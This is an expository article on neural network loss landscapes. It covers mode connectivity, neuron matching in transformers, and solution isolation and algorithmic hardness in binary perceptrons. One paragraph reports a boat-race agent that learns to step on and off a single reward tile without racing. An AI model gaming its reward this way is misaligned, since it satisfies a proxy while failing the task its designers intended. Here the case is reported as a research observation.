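*Theory II* (2017), a study of image networks with far more weights than they need, describes their loss landscape as a collection of basins, each with its own flat global minimum. A year later, Draxler et al. and Garipov et al. independently found curved paths of nearly constant loss between separately trained image networks. Researchers call this mode connectivity, where a mode is a solution reached by a training run.

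The simplest search uses a path with one bend. The path runs straight from the trained network θ_A to a third weight setting θ_C, then straight to the trained network θ_B. The search trains only θ_C, using gradient steps as in ordinary training. Each step picks a random point on the path, computes the gradient of the loss there, and moves θ_C to lower the loss at that point.

A single bend in the path between two solutions can greatly reduce the highest loss along it. In the two-weight model abx, a bend at (1, 1) lowers the highest loss between the solutions (2, ½) and (½, 2) from 0.158 to 0.008.

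### Straight paths after matching the neurons

Linear mode connectivity is the stricter case in which the straight line itself has low loss. The barrier on that line is

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of { L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)] }.

B is the largest amount by which the convexity inequality fails along the line, so B = 0 for any convex loss. Two networks are linearly connected when B is close to zero.

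Separately trained networks usually fail this test, partly because of permutation symmetry. For example, the barrier between the two orderings of the network for |x| disappears once we reorder one to match the other. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that something similar holds for trained networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) states the conjecture as follows: if two trained networks are wide enough, then with high probability some reordering of one network's neurons makes the barrier between them small. This is a strong claim because separately trained networks, unlike the two in the example, are not reordered copies of each other.

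Even a layer of 100 neurons has far too many orderings to try them all. Weight matching, a method from Ainsworth and colleagues, scores how similar each neuron in one network is to each neuron in the other and picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. For a single layer of m neurons, a standard algorithm finds the best pairing in roughly m³ steps. In a deeper network, the best ordering of one layer depends on the layers next to it, and the joint problem is too hard to solve exactly, so the method improves one layer at a time. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, matching removed enough of the barrier only after Ainsworth and colleagues widened two standard image networks, ResNet-20 by a factor of 32 and VGG-16 by a factor of 4.

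### Transformers have more symmetries to match

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, represents each piece of text or patch of an image as a vector. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. A layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which is an ordinary hidden layer of neurons. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the changes that leave a network's function intact into four classes, each including the one before.

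- Permutations reorder units. Hidden neurons with a smooth nonlinearity allow only this.
- Semi-permutations can also split one unit into several that share its work. ReLU neurons and attention heads allow this, because the shares add up to the original output.
- Orthogonal transformations rotate or reflect the residual stream. The normalization step that acts on the stream depends only on a vector's length, so if every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it turns with it, the output stays the same.
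- Invertible transformations apply where one matrix directly multiplies another. A head's attention scores, for example, depend only on the product of its query and key matrices, so we can insert any invertible matrix between the two along with its inverse.

Theus and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers: Vision Transformers, which classify images, and two GPT-2-style language models. They compared ways of matching one network to another. The most thorough, which they call learned matching, uses gradient descent to adjust the reordering and the rotation to lower the loss near the middle of the line. The matched network still computes exactly what it did before, so this isn't retraining. The table gives the barriers on test data.

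| Matching method | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| by neuron activity | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| by weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| learned, only permuting the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| learned, rotating the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

A language model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct next token. A barrier of 4.35 therefore means that, at the worst point on the line, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1/77 of what the trained networks assign. With a barrier of 0.41, it is about two thirds.

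Learned matching and weight matching find only modestly different rotations and nearly identical orderings. On CIFAR-10, that small correction to the weight-matching solution removes the remaining barrier of 0.36. A sizeable barrier after matching may therefore come from a slightly wrong match.

These results show that the solutions are connected up to symmetry, but not that the original solutions are connected. Matching replaces θ_B with π(θ_B), a different point that computes the same function, and the low-loss line leads to that point. If π is a rotation of the stream, applying it gradually gives a path of constant loss from θ_B to π(θ_B). A reordering or a reflection does not by itself give such a path, so the results leave open whether the permuted copies of a solution are connected to one another.

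The line also lies in the parameter space of a rewritten network, in which the products of the attention matrices replace the matrices themselves. A straight line between two of these products generally does not correspond to a straight line between the original matrices.

### When no straight path turns up

Symmetries differ between architectures. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that decides how much each contributes for a given input. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove that the gate's symmetries consist of reordering the experts and adding the same amount to every expert's score. After matching the experts of independently trained models, they find low-loss straight lines between the models.

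Later results by Tran, Bui and colleagues are more mixed. Their *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) studies how a transformer's symmetries depend on how it encodes the order of its input. Many current language models use rotary encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on their positions. These rotations sit between the query and key matrices, so an inserted matrix and its inverse cancel only if the matrix commutes with the rotations. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the matrix's free parameters from 4,096 to 64, with a scaling and an angle for each of the 32 pairs of dimensions.

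Tran and colleagues reset part or all of a trained transformer to random weights, retrained what they had reset several times, matched the resulting networks, and measured performance at 25 points along each line between them. The lines had low loss when the researchers reset only the attention layers, but when they reset the whole network, they found low-loss lines only for small datasets. They found none for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, or for three large text collections, even after trying many orderings of the attention heads and several random starts.

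Nobody has a complete description of a deep transformer's symmetries, and nobody can certify that a given match is the best one. In tests that checked all 24 orderings of four attention heads, the one the matching method chose ranked between second and fifth on average. Checking every ordering is much harder with twelve heads, which have about 479 million.

Using a more flexible search, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found low-loss paths on the same text collections. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, they trained GPT-2-style models with about 30 million parameters on five collections, including the three on which Tran and colleagues found no low-loss straight line. When they matched the models using the learned method of Theus and colleagues, the barriers on straight lines were between 0.18 and 0.45. Adding one trainable bend to the path reduced every average barrier to 0.06 or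 less. These models are smaller than the ones Tran and colleagues used, so the two results don't conflict directly. They suggest that many solutions that look separate along a straight line are joined by a nearly straight path.

### Very wide networks need no matching

If a network is wide enough, matching may be unnecessary. Ito and colleagues averaged pairs of separately trained image networks, 16 or 32 times their usual width, without matching them. On CIFAR-10, the averaged network's accuracy was 1.3 percentage points below that of the originals for one architecture and 2.7 points below for another. On MNIST, it was half a point below. Weight matching made the average worse in three of the four cases, although the results varied a lot across the three pairs in each case.

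The penalized model with two linear neurons, f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, shows how this can work if we drop the penalty for simplicity. Suppose network A uses only the first neuron, with a₁ = b₁ = 1, and network B uses only the second, with a₂ = b₂ = 1. Both compute x. In their average all four weights are ½, so the output is (¼ + ¼)x = ½x. The two networks do not interfere, but each contributes only a quarter of its original output because averaging halves the weights in both layers. Doubling the averaged network's output restores the function exactly.

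Ito and colleagues find approximately this pattern in their wide networks. Each network relies on a small share of its neurons, two networks mostly rely on different ones, and the weights of one respond only weakly to the activity of the other. With L layers, the network with averaged weights outputs about (½)^L times the sum of the two networks' outputs. The class with the highest score usually stays the same, so accuracy is largely preserved, but the scores are too small and the loss is high. Ito and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by a constant fitted on a fifth of the test data, which lowers the barriers to between 0.013 and 0.087. If we built that constant into the weights of the last layer, a path with low uncorrected loss would connect the networks, but it would be curved. The straight line between them still has a barrier in the uncorrected loss.

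Accuracy also stayed high when they randomly shuffled one network's neurons before averaging. At these widths, then, low-loss paths seem to lead to arbitrary copies of the other network, whereas matching only shows a path to a matched copy.

The effect depends on the strong weight decay used in training, which shrinks all weights a little at every step and leaves most neurons nearly idle. When Ito and colleagues reduced the decay from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers returned. The idle neurons serve the same purpose as the spare neuron in the width proofs, but a network of ordinary width isn't guaranteed to have them.

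### Different optimizers find different solutions

Most connectivity experiments compare networks from the same training method. Zhang and colleagues also compare networks trained with two different optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. AdamW, the standard choice for language models, scales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the update across directions. The resulting weight matrices differ measurably. In one layer, the stable rank, roughly the number of directions in which a matrix acts strongly, was about 61 after AdamW and 140 after Muon.

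A path with one bend still joins the AdamW and Muon models. Their losses were 3.51 and 3.48, and the loss was at most 3.55 at the five points reported between them. The stable rank rose steadily along the path, so the path passes through models unlike those either optimizer normally produces.

Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, find a sharper contrast when they compare stochastic gradient descent with a quasi-Newton method. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data, while the quasi-Newton method also estimates how the loss curves to choose its steps. They trained four small networks on MNIST from 75 random starts with each method and kept the 48 results with the lowest training loss. For each set of solutions, they drew 300 random pairs and searched for a path between the two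 solutions in each pair. Each path was a straight line plus ten sine waves whose sizes the search adjusted. They recorded the highest loss on each path.

The quasi-Newton method reached considerably lower training loss, but in three of the four networks its solutions were further apart and had higher barriers between them. The exception was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Yu and Morozov describe the quasi-Newton solutions as deeper and more isolated. "Isolated" here means separated by higher barriers, so an isolated solution can still have other solutions right next to it.

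It is also unclear whether the use of curvature explains the difference. The quasi-Newton method used the whole training set at each step, while stochastic gradient descent used batches of 64 images, so the randomness of the batches could be responsible. In two of the four networks, the barriers between fully trained quasi-Newton solutions were no higher than those between the versions that Yu and Morozov had stopped early to avoid overfitting. The highest loss on a path found by a search is also only an upper limit on the true barrier, so some of the difference may exist because good paths are harder to find between points that are further apart.

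The same limit applies to every path search. Finding a low-loss path shows that two solutions are connected, provided the loss also stays low between the measured points. If a search finds only high-loss paths, the solutions may still be connected by a path it missed. Proving that they are disconnected requires an argument that covers every possible path, as the determinant argument for narrow networks does.

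The choice of optimizer also shows that training does not sample solutions evenly. All the networks in these experiments come from a handful of training methods. A region of solutions that none of these methods reaches could be disconnected from the rest, and experiments of this kind could not reveal this.

The experiments also look at low loss rather than minimal loss, and often at loss on test data rather than training data, which makes connection easier to find. In the two-point example, an experimenter would call the flat function and the dip connected because the barrier between them is so low. Training of language models stops well above their minimal training loss, so low-loss paths between them are little evidence about whether the exact minima are connected.

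### What lies around a single solution

One can also start from a single trained network, rather than joining two, and follow the solutions outwards. *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) does this with a loss that measures how far the network's outputs have moved from the starting network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. At the start, this loss and its gradient are zero, so the effect of a small step depends on the curvature. The method finds directions with near-zero curvature, takes a small step in one of them, and corrects the remaining error with a few steps of gradient descent. When the error after correction gets too large, it recomputes these directions.

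On the two-weight model, this procedure traces the hyperbola. At (1, 1), the loss ½(ab − 1)² has curvature 2 in the direction (1, 1) and curvature 0 in the direction (1, −1). A step in the flat direction leads to (1.1, 0.9), where ab = 0.99 and the loss is 0.00005. The correction then moves the weights back onto the hyperbola at about (1.104, 0.905), where the flat direction is slightly different.

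Huang and colleagues steered the walk in a Vision Transformer with 22 million weights to make its internal representations of images as different as possible from the original ones. After the weights had changed by 1.3 per cent, seven other trained vision models, and even an untrained transformer, had representations more similar to the original network's than the altered network did. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point. Connected solutions that are close together can therefore have very different internal representations.

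Connected solutions can also behave differently if the loss allows it. In a boat-race game, an agent is meant to go round a track clockwise, but it receives a stand-in reward each time it enters certain tiles in the right direction. Huang and colleagues trained ten agents that raced properly, then gradually changed each agent's parameters while preserving only the stand-in reward. Three of the ten ended up stepping on and off a single tile, collecting reward without making any progress.

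In image networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-100, the fraction of directions in which a small step barely changes the outputs grew with width and shrank as the number of classes increased. It was large even for the smallest network on the hardest task. But the method holds the outputs fixed only on a limited set of inputs, and because it searches locally, it cannot show whether other solutions exist in a separate region.

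Another approach is to perturb a model's weights at random and test what it can still do. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large language models sit in basins, within which a perturbed model still completes its tasks. An earlier study by Peng and colleagues found a gradual decline instead. The 2025 paper attributes the disagreement mainly to what each study measured. Peng and colleagues measured the probability of given text, which changes smoothly with the weights, whereas a task is either solved or not.

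The basin's floor is flat partly because of that threshold, just as the isolated minimum of the penalized two-weight model becomes an oval once we accept a slightly higher loss. The paper argues that the threshold doesn't explain all of the flatness, because perturbed models often phrase an answer differently and still get it right. Either way, a basin describes the surroundings of one solution, so two models could each be in a wide basin with a barrier between them.

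### The argument that there is always a way round

People often argue that large networks must have connected solutions simply because they have so many weights. The argument goes roughly like this.

1. Where the gradient vanishes, the loss can curve up or down in each of n directions. A local minimum needs all n to curve up, which is extremely unlikely when n is large.
2. Nearly all points with zero gradient are therefore saddles, so a search can almost always keep going down.
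3. A hill between two solutions blocks only some of the routes between them, and with so many directions, some route leads round it.
4. The solutions therefore form one connected region.

A point with 100 directions would be a local minimum with probability 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31, if each direction curved up or down like an independent coin toss, but the directions are not independent. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, trace the idea that local minima are rare to an analogy with spin glasses, which are models of disordered magnets. In spin glasses, saddles dominate in high dimensions and poor local minima are exponentially rare. They point out that nobody has verified the analogy's assumptions, such as independence between variables, for practical networks. Points with low loss also have few downward directions, unlike points with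 high loss, so the coin-toss estimate fails where the solutions are.

Even if saddles do vastly outnumber minima, it doesn't follow that the minima are connected. Take the loss

L(w) = (w₁² − 1)² + (w₂² − 1)² + … + (w_n² − 1)².

Its gradient vanishes wherever every weight is −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3^n points. The 2^n points without a zero are global minima, and the others are saddles, except for the local maximum where every weight is 0. With 100 weights, there are about 10^30 minima, but they make up only about one in 4 × 10^17 of these points. There are no bad local minima, and a search can reach a solution from almost anywhere by only going downhill, even though every solution is isolated.

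This example also shows that extra dimensions don't always let a path avoid a high-loss region, because that depends on the region's shape. Any path from w₁ = 1 to w₁ = −1 has to cross w₁ = 0, where the loss is at least 1 whatever the other weights are. We can walk around a post but not around an endless wall, and the set w₁ = 0 is like an endless wall in any number of dimensions.

Neural networks can have such walls too. Zhang and colleagues construct a dataset for a network with d inputs and two ReLU neurons, in which the samples come in opposite pairs, x and −x. A neuron without a bias can respond to only one sample in a pair, so each neuron has to respond to one sample from every pair. If all the desired outputs are 1, every way of dividing the pairs between the neurons gives a perfect fit. To switch to another division, a neuron has to stop responding to one sample in a pair before it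 responds to the other, and in between, one of the two samples gets an output of 0. The loss is then at least ½, so the solutions form 2^d separate pieces. Adding dimensions in this way makes the solutions less connected: with 10 inputs the network has 22 weights and 1,024 pieces, and with 100 inputs it has 202 weights and about 10^30 pieces. Zhang and colleagues also choose the data so that AdamW and Muon favour solutions in different pieces.

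Adding neurons has the opposite effect. The dataset has 2d samples, so by Nguyen's theorem 2d + 1 neurons are enough to connect all the pieces. Both changes add weights, but only the extra neurons make others redundant, which lets a path get past the wall. Huang and Deng describe the minima of heavily overparameterized networks as connected manifolds, citing path experiments and a theorem of this kind. Only the experiments support that description for networks of practical width.

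A path around a barrier can also exist but be hard to find. *Theory II* notes that the region of lower loss around a trained network takes up so little volume that a random perturbation has almost no chance of landing in it. In 1,000 dimensions, halving a ball's radius divides its volume by about 10^301. Searches for paths between trained networks succeed because they follow gradients instead of trying random directions.

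## Binary weights: most solutions are isolated, and algorithms find the others

The isolated solutions described so far came from a penalty on the weights or from a specially built loss or dataset. When each weight can take only two values, isolation can be the norm. The best-studied example is the binary perceptron, a single neuron whose weights are either +1 or −1. Nearly all solutions of a large binary perceptron are isolated, but efficient algorithms still find the rare ones that are not isolated.

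### A single neuron with two-valued weights

A binary perceptron with n weights outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its n inputs. Its training data are m input patterns, each with a desired sign. The loss is the number of patterns it gets wrong, and a solution gets every pattern right. If a pattern's desired sign is −1, we can flip the sign of every entry and ask for +1 instead. Each pattern then imposes one constraint, that its weighted sum must be positive.

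For the pattern (0.9, −0.4, 0.2), the weights (1, 1, 1) give a sum of 0.7, which satisfies the constraint. Flipping the third weight lowers the sum to 0.3, which is still positive, but flipping the first lowers it to −1.1 and breaks the constraint.

In the standard model, the pattern entries are independent random variables with mean 0 and variance 1, so the sum has a typical size of √n. A stricter version requires each sum to be at least κ√n, where κ is the margin. The margin is zero below unless stated otherwise. The other main parameter is the constraint density α = m/n, the number of patterns per weight.

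A fixed weight setting satisfies a random constraint with probability ½, so the average number of solutions is 2^n × 2^(−m) = 2^((1−α)n). Above α = 1 there are almost never any solutions, but the actual limit, the capacity, is lower. In 1989 Krauth and Mézard calculated it as about 0.833 with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that often gives correct answers but doesn't prove them. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) recounts the decades of work it took to confirm this value. Ding and Sun proved that solutions exist below it, and Brice Huang proved that there are none above it.

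The average number of solutions is misleading because a tiny share of datasets, each with a huge number of solutions, dominates it. With 1,000 weights and α = 0.9, the average is about 10^30, although nearly every dataset has no solutions.

If the weights were continuous, the solutions would not be isolated. Each constraint restricts the weights to a half-space, so the region that satisfies all the constraints is convex and therefore connected. The binary solutions are the corners of a hypercube that lie in this region.

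### Why nearby settings fail

Krauth and Mézard's calculation also suggested that typical solutions lie in small clusters far from one another. In *Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem*, Huang, Wong and Kabashima (2013) calculated the number of pairs of solutions at each distance and concluded that a typical solution forms a cluster of its own. This property, now known as strong freezing, means that nearly every solution differs from every other in at least a fixed fraction δ of its weights, however large n is.

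The reason is geometric. Two settings that differ in k of the n weights are vectors, and the angle between them has cosine 1 − 2k/n, so it is about 2√(k/n) radians when k/n is small. A random constraint cuts the space in two along a plane through the origin. If the first setting is on the right side, the second is on the wrong side with probability equal to the angle divided by π, or about (2/π)√(k/n).

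With 10,000 weights, a single flip therefore breaks a given constraint with probability (2/π)/100, or about 0.0064. At α = 0.5 there are 5,000 constraints, so one flip breaks about 32 of them on average. If we treat the constraints as independent, the chance that none of them breaks is about 1.4 × 10^−14. Only 10,000 settings are one flip away, so very probably none of them is a solution.

There are more settings at greater distances, but each one breaks more constraints. The table continues the estimate for n = 10,000 and α = 0.5.

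| Weights flipped | Settings at this distance | Chance that a given one is a solution | Expected number of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^4 | 1.4 × 10^−14 | 1.4 × 10^−10 |
| 5 | 8 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^−32 | 6 × 10^−14 |
| 10 | 3 × 10^33 | 7 × 10^−45 | 2 × 10^−11 |
| 15 | 8 × 10^47 | 6 × 10^−55 | 5 × 10^−7 |
| 20 | 4 × 10^61 | 2 × 10^−63 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 6 × 10^74 | 5 × 10^−71 | 33,000 |

The chance that a setting k flips away from a solution is also a solution falls like e^(−c√(nk)), with c = 2α/π in this estimate. There are at most (en/k)^k such settings, where e is Euler's number. With δ = k/n, the falling probability outweighs the number of settings when √δ × ln(e/δ) < c. The left side goes to zero as δ does, so for every positive constraint density α there is some δ below which a typical solution has no other solution within δn flips.

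That δ is only about 0.002 at α = 0.5 and about 0.00003 at α = 0.1, so isolation shows up only in large perceptrons. With 1,000 weights and α = 0.5, the estimate gives 0.04 solutions one flip away from a typical solution and 0.27 two flips away. With 10,000 weights and α = 0.1, it gives about 17 solutions one flip away. Huang and colleagues also find that for α below 0.5, the nearest solutions differ in at most a thousandth of the weights. They suggest this is why simple local searches can succeed when n and α are small.

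Strong freezing at every density is unusual. It occurs here because every constraint involves every weight. In many other random constraint problems, each constraint involves only a few variables, so some variables appear in no constraint and can flip freely. Every solution therefore belongs to a large cluster.

### From an estimate to a proof

The estimate is based on the planted model, in which we pick a setting of the weights first and then draw random patterns that it fits. In the real problem, the patterns come first and we look for a setting that fits them. The planted model favours datasets with many solutions, because any of those solutions could have been the setting we picked. It describes typical datasets well only if the number of solutions is rarely far below its average.

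This condition holds for the symmetric binary perceptron, a variant in which each sum must lie between −κ√n and κ√n. Perkins and Xu (*Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, 2021) proved strong freezing for this variant by adding the constraints one at a time and tracking the number of solutions. Their proof relied on an assumption about the shape of one function, which they checked only by plotting it. Abbe, Li and Sly gave a different proof in the same year. Neither method works for the original perceptron, where the typical number of solutions is exponentially smaller than the average number.

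Gong and Li proved strong freezing for the original perceptron in October 2026. For every positive constraint density and every margin, there are positive numbers δ and c such that, for large enough n, with probability at least 1 − e^(−c√n), all but a fraction e^(−c√n) of the solutions have no other solution within Hamming distance δn. The theorem also covers the symmetric variant.

The proof bounds the average fraction of solutions that have a close neighbour. The denominator of this fraction is the number of solutions, Z, which depends on the same constraints that determine whether two particular settings are both solutions. The earlier proofs dealt with this dependence by controlling how much Z varies, which nobody can do well enough for the original perceptron.

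Gong and Li avoid the problem by using a form of the FKG inequality. Suppose that one setting is a solution and a second setting is close to it. Adding a constraint that the first setting satisfies can only remove other solutions, so it can only lower the chance that the second setting survives and can only raise 1/Z. When two quantities respond in opposite directions to the same independent random inputs, the average of their product is at most the product of their averages. Gong and Li can therefore bound the second setting's chance of survival separately from Z. They then only need to compare e^(−c√(nk)) with the number of settings k flips away.

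The inequality requires independent inputs, which a fixed number of constraints doesn't provide, so Gong and Li let the number of constraints vary randomly around m. Returning to exactly m constraints weakens the bound by a factor of at most 3√m, which hardly matters next to e^(−c√n). The AI model GPT-6 proposed this step.

Typical settings of binary weights stay isolated even when some errors are allowed, whereas with continuous weights, accepting a slightly higher loss turns an isolated solution into a small region of solutions. Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026) find this using the replica method in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*. They give each setting a probability that shrinks exponentially with its number of errors, and the result holds however mild the penalty for errors. Typical settings stay isolated because the loss jumps by a whole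 error as soon as a weighted sum crosses zero. If the loss instead grows in proportion to how far the sum is on the wrong side, typical settings are no longer isolated, except in the limit where no violations are allowed.

### Efficient algorithms work anyway

Isolated solutions should be hard to find by local search, since improving a setting step by step gives no way to reach a solution whose neighbours all fail. Other random problems seem to support this. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (Gamarnik, 2025) describes one example, random K-SAT, in which each constraint involves K true-or-false variables. As the number of constraints per variable (the density) grows, most solutions split into clusters that are far apart. For large K, this happens at roughly the density where the best known efficient algorithms stop working, although solutions exist up to a density about K/log K times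 higher. If isolation made problems hard in general, the binary perceptron would be hard at every density.

*Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the efficient algorithms that are proven to find solutions. Kim and Roche's 1998 algorithm sets the weights in stages by majority vote and succeeds with high probability when the density α is below 0.005. Li, Schramm and Zhou raised this limit to 0.1 in 2025. Other methods have no such guarantee but work at much higher densities in experiments.

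Baldassi and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2015. They argued that, besides the isolated solutions, there are rare dense regions containing exponentially many solutions close together, and that efficient algorithms end up in these regions. Almost all solutions are isolated, but algorithms don't sample them at random. We therefore can't infer how likely a search is to find a given kind of solution from how many of that kind exist, which is a difficulty for counting arguments about what training finds.

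A solution can have many neighbours if none of its constraints is close to breaking. In a perceptron with 10,000 weights, for example, a solution with a margin of 0.1 keeps every sum at 10 or above. Flipping one weight changes a sum by twice one entry of the pattern, so only an entry larger than 5 in size can make the sum negative. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the chance that an entry is this large and has the harmful sign is about 1 in 3.5 million. Even with 5,000 constraints, more than 99 per cent of single flips lead to another solution.

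*On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues, 2023) analyses such solutions in the symmetric variant. It starts from typical solutions to a stricter problem, where each sum has to lie in a narrower window. These solutions are isolated from one another, but when the window widens to its original size, exponentially many new solutions appear around each of them. The proof covers low constraint densities and assumes that the number of nearby solutions doesn't vary too much between datasets.

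Even in a dense region, there might be no path of single flips between solutions. In *How to escape atypical regions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, Barbier (2024) points out that most of these new solutions differ from the original one in a fixed fraction of the weights. Barbier therefore studies chains of solutions in which each differs from the last by one flip. In calculations and simulations, these chains can reach solutions uncorrelated with their starting point if the window is wide enough.

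The strongest evidence for connected regions is a 2022 proof by Abbe, Li and Sly. They showed that at low constraint densities, some solutions form a cluster that stretches almost all the way across the hypercube and is connected by single weight flips. A majority-vote algorithm finds solutions in this cluster. In the symmetric variant, the cluster contains an exponentially small fraction of all solutions. Gong and Li's theorem implies that it also contains only a small fraction in the original perceptron, because every solution in the cluster has another solution one flip away and is therefore one of the few exceptions to strong freezing.

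### Stable algorithms cannot rely on isolated solutions

The existence of dense regions doesn't by itself prevent an algorithm from also finding some special isolated solutions, but Gong and colleagues show that a large class of algorithms, which they call stable, cannot do so reliably. An algorithm is stable if a slight random change to all the patterns changes only a vanishing fraction of the weights it outputs. For a perceptron with 10,000 weights, a slight change means altering each entry by a few per cent of its typical size. Kim and Roche's algorithm is stable, and so is any algorithm that computes its output as a polynomial of moderately low degree in the pattern entries.

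Gong and colleagues prove two theorems for the original perceptron with normally distributed entries. Here, a solution is isolated if every other solution differs from it in more than a fixed fraction of the weights, and an algorithm locates a solution if its output is close enough to identify it. First, at any density and margin, a stable algorithm locates an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842 when n is large. Second, if a stable algorithm finds some solution with probability close to 1, that solution is isolated with probability close to 0.

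The proof of the first theorem starts by assuming that a stable algorithm usually locates an isolated solution. We run the algorithm on one dataset, then again after slightly changing the patterns. Because the algorithm is stable, the second output is close to the first. The second output is also close to an isolated solution of the changed dataset, so a small ball around the first output usually contains exactly one solution of that dataset.

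Each setting in the ball is a solution of the changed dataset with probability at most about ½. At the old isolated solution, flipping any one weight broke a constraint, so at least one sum must have been very close to its limit. The random change pushes that sum past its limit about half the time. Every other setting in the ball had already broken a constraint, and the change repairs that constraint at most about half the time.

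Let S be the probability that the ball contains exactly one solution. Because no setting has more than about an even chance, we can divide the settings in the ball into two groups that each have a substantial chance of containing a solution. The product of the two chances is at least 2S²/9. The settings are all close together, so patterns that suit one tend to suit the others, and a solution in one group does not make a solution in the other less likely. Both groups therefore contain a solution with probability at least 2S²/9, in which case the ball contains at least two. The probability of two or more solutions is at most 1 − S, so 2S²/9 ≤ 1 − S, and S is at most 0.842.

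The second theorem uses the same division into two groups. If one group contains no solution, the other is more likely to contain none, so the ball is sometimes empty. This is incompatible with an algorithm that nearly always succeeds.

When Gong and colleagues published these theorems, strong freezing was still a conjecture for the original perceptron. It has since been proved, and the two results together show that every stable algorithm that succeeds with high probability returns one of the rare solutions that have close neighbours. The bound of 0.842 doesn't exclude a stable algorithm that finds an isolated solution half the time and otherwise fails, although Gong and colleagues hope to lower the bound to zero. Neither of their theorems applies to unstable algorithms.

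### The overlap gap property

Researchers usually prove limits on stable algorithms differently, using gaps in the distances between solutions. *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) defines a problem as having this property if there are two distances ν₁ < ν₂ such that any two solutions are either at most ν₁ apart or at least ν₂ apart. A solution here is any setting whose loss is within a chosen amount of the minimum. The overlap of two binary settings is the fraction of weights on which they agree minus the fraction on which they differ, so a gap in the distances is also a gap in the overlaps.

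Strong freezing does not imply an overlap gap, because freezing allows rare exceptions but the gap must hold for every pair of solutions. Solutions in a dense region can be at intermediate distances from one another. Even a problem in which every solution is isolated may have no gap. In the earlier example with 2^n isolated minima, one for each choice of signs, two minima can differ in any number of signs from 1 to n.

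To rule out stable algorithms, researchers need a stronger version of the gap, one that also holds for pairs of solutions to different but related datasets. *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems* (2020) uses this version to rule out low-degree polynomials, simple Boolean circuits and Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise. The argument has four steps.

1. Take two independent datasets and turn the first into the second through a long series of small changes.
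2. Run the algorithm on every dataset in the series. Because it is stable, its output changes only a little each time.
3. Measure the distance from each output to the first output. This distance starts at zero. It ends above ν₂ if solutions of unrelated datasets are always that far apart, which has to be proved separately.
4. Somewhere along the way the distance must lie between ν₁ and ν₂, where no solution can be. The algorithm must therefore have failed on at least one dataset.

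Suppose there are 1,000 weights and the gap runs from 50 to 200 flips. An algorithm that succeeds on every dataset in the series must at some point jump across the gap, changing at least 150 of its output weights in a single step. A stable algorithm cannot do this. *The Quantum Overlap Gap Property and Algorithmic Hardness* (2026) illustrates the same argument with the search for large cliques, which are groups of nodes in a random graph that are all linked to one another. The determinant argument for narrow networks is similar, because a quantity that changes gradually has to pass through a value that no solution can have.

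In *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron*, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) define a version of the property for larger groups, which holds when no m solutions have pairwise overlaps that all lie in the same narrow range. If no two solutions have an overlap in that range, no three can have all their overlaps in it, but the reverse isn't true. Larger groups can therefore reveal a gap at lower constraint densities, where pairs of solutions still exist at every distance.

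For the original perceptron, Malatesta and colleagues estimate that a gap is present above a constraint density of about 0.784, below the capacity of 0.833. Between these two densities, solutions exist but stable algorithms should fail to find them. The estimate comes from a replica calculation that gives inconsistent results for large groups of solutions, so the gap may begin at a somewhat lower density. In experiments with 8,000 weights, a message-passing algorithm, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight from the constraints, stopped finding solutions as the density rose. Allowing some errors let the algorithm work at higher densities and also raised the estimated start of the gap.

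Theorems locate the gap more precisely in the symmetric variant at low constraint densities. Barbier and colleagues cite results by Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues in terms of κ, which sets the width of the window allowed for each sum. Up to constant factors, an efficient algorithm works when κ is above √α, and there is an overlap gap when κ is below √(α/ln(1/α)). Solutions exist down to a κ of about 1.25 × 2^(−1/α). At α = 0.1, these expressions are about 0.32, 0.21 and 0.001, so solutions exist for windows far narrower than known algorithms can handle.

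A different output function can remove the easy range. In the square wave perceptron of Benedetti and colleagues, the output alternates between +1 and −1 in stripes as the sum grows. No sum can be further than half a stripe from an edge, so narrow stripes prevent the slack that gives a solution many neighbours. As the stripes get narrower, solutions still exist up to α = 1, but the estimated gap extends to every density between 0 and 1. Benedetti and colleagues suggest that such perceptrons could be useful in cryptography, which relies on problems that are hard to solve.

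### Easy problems with a gap

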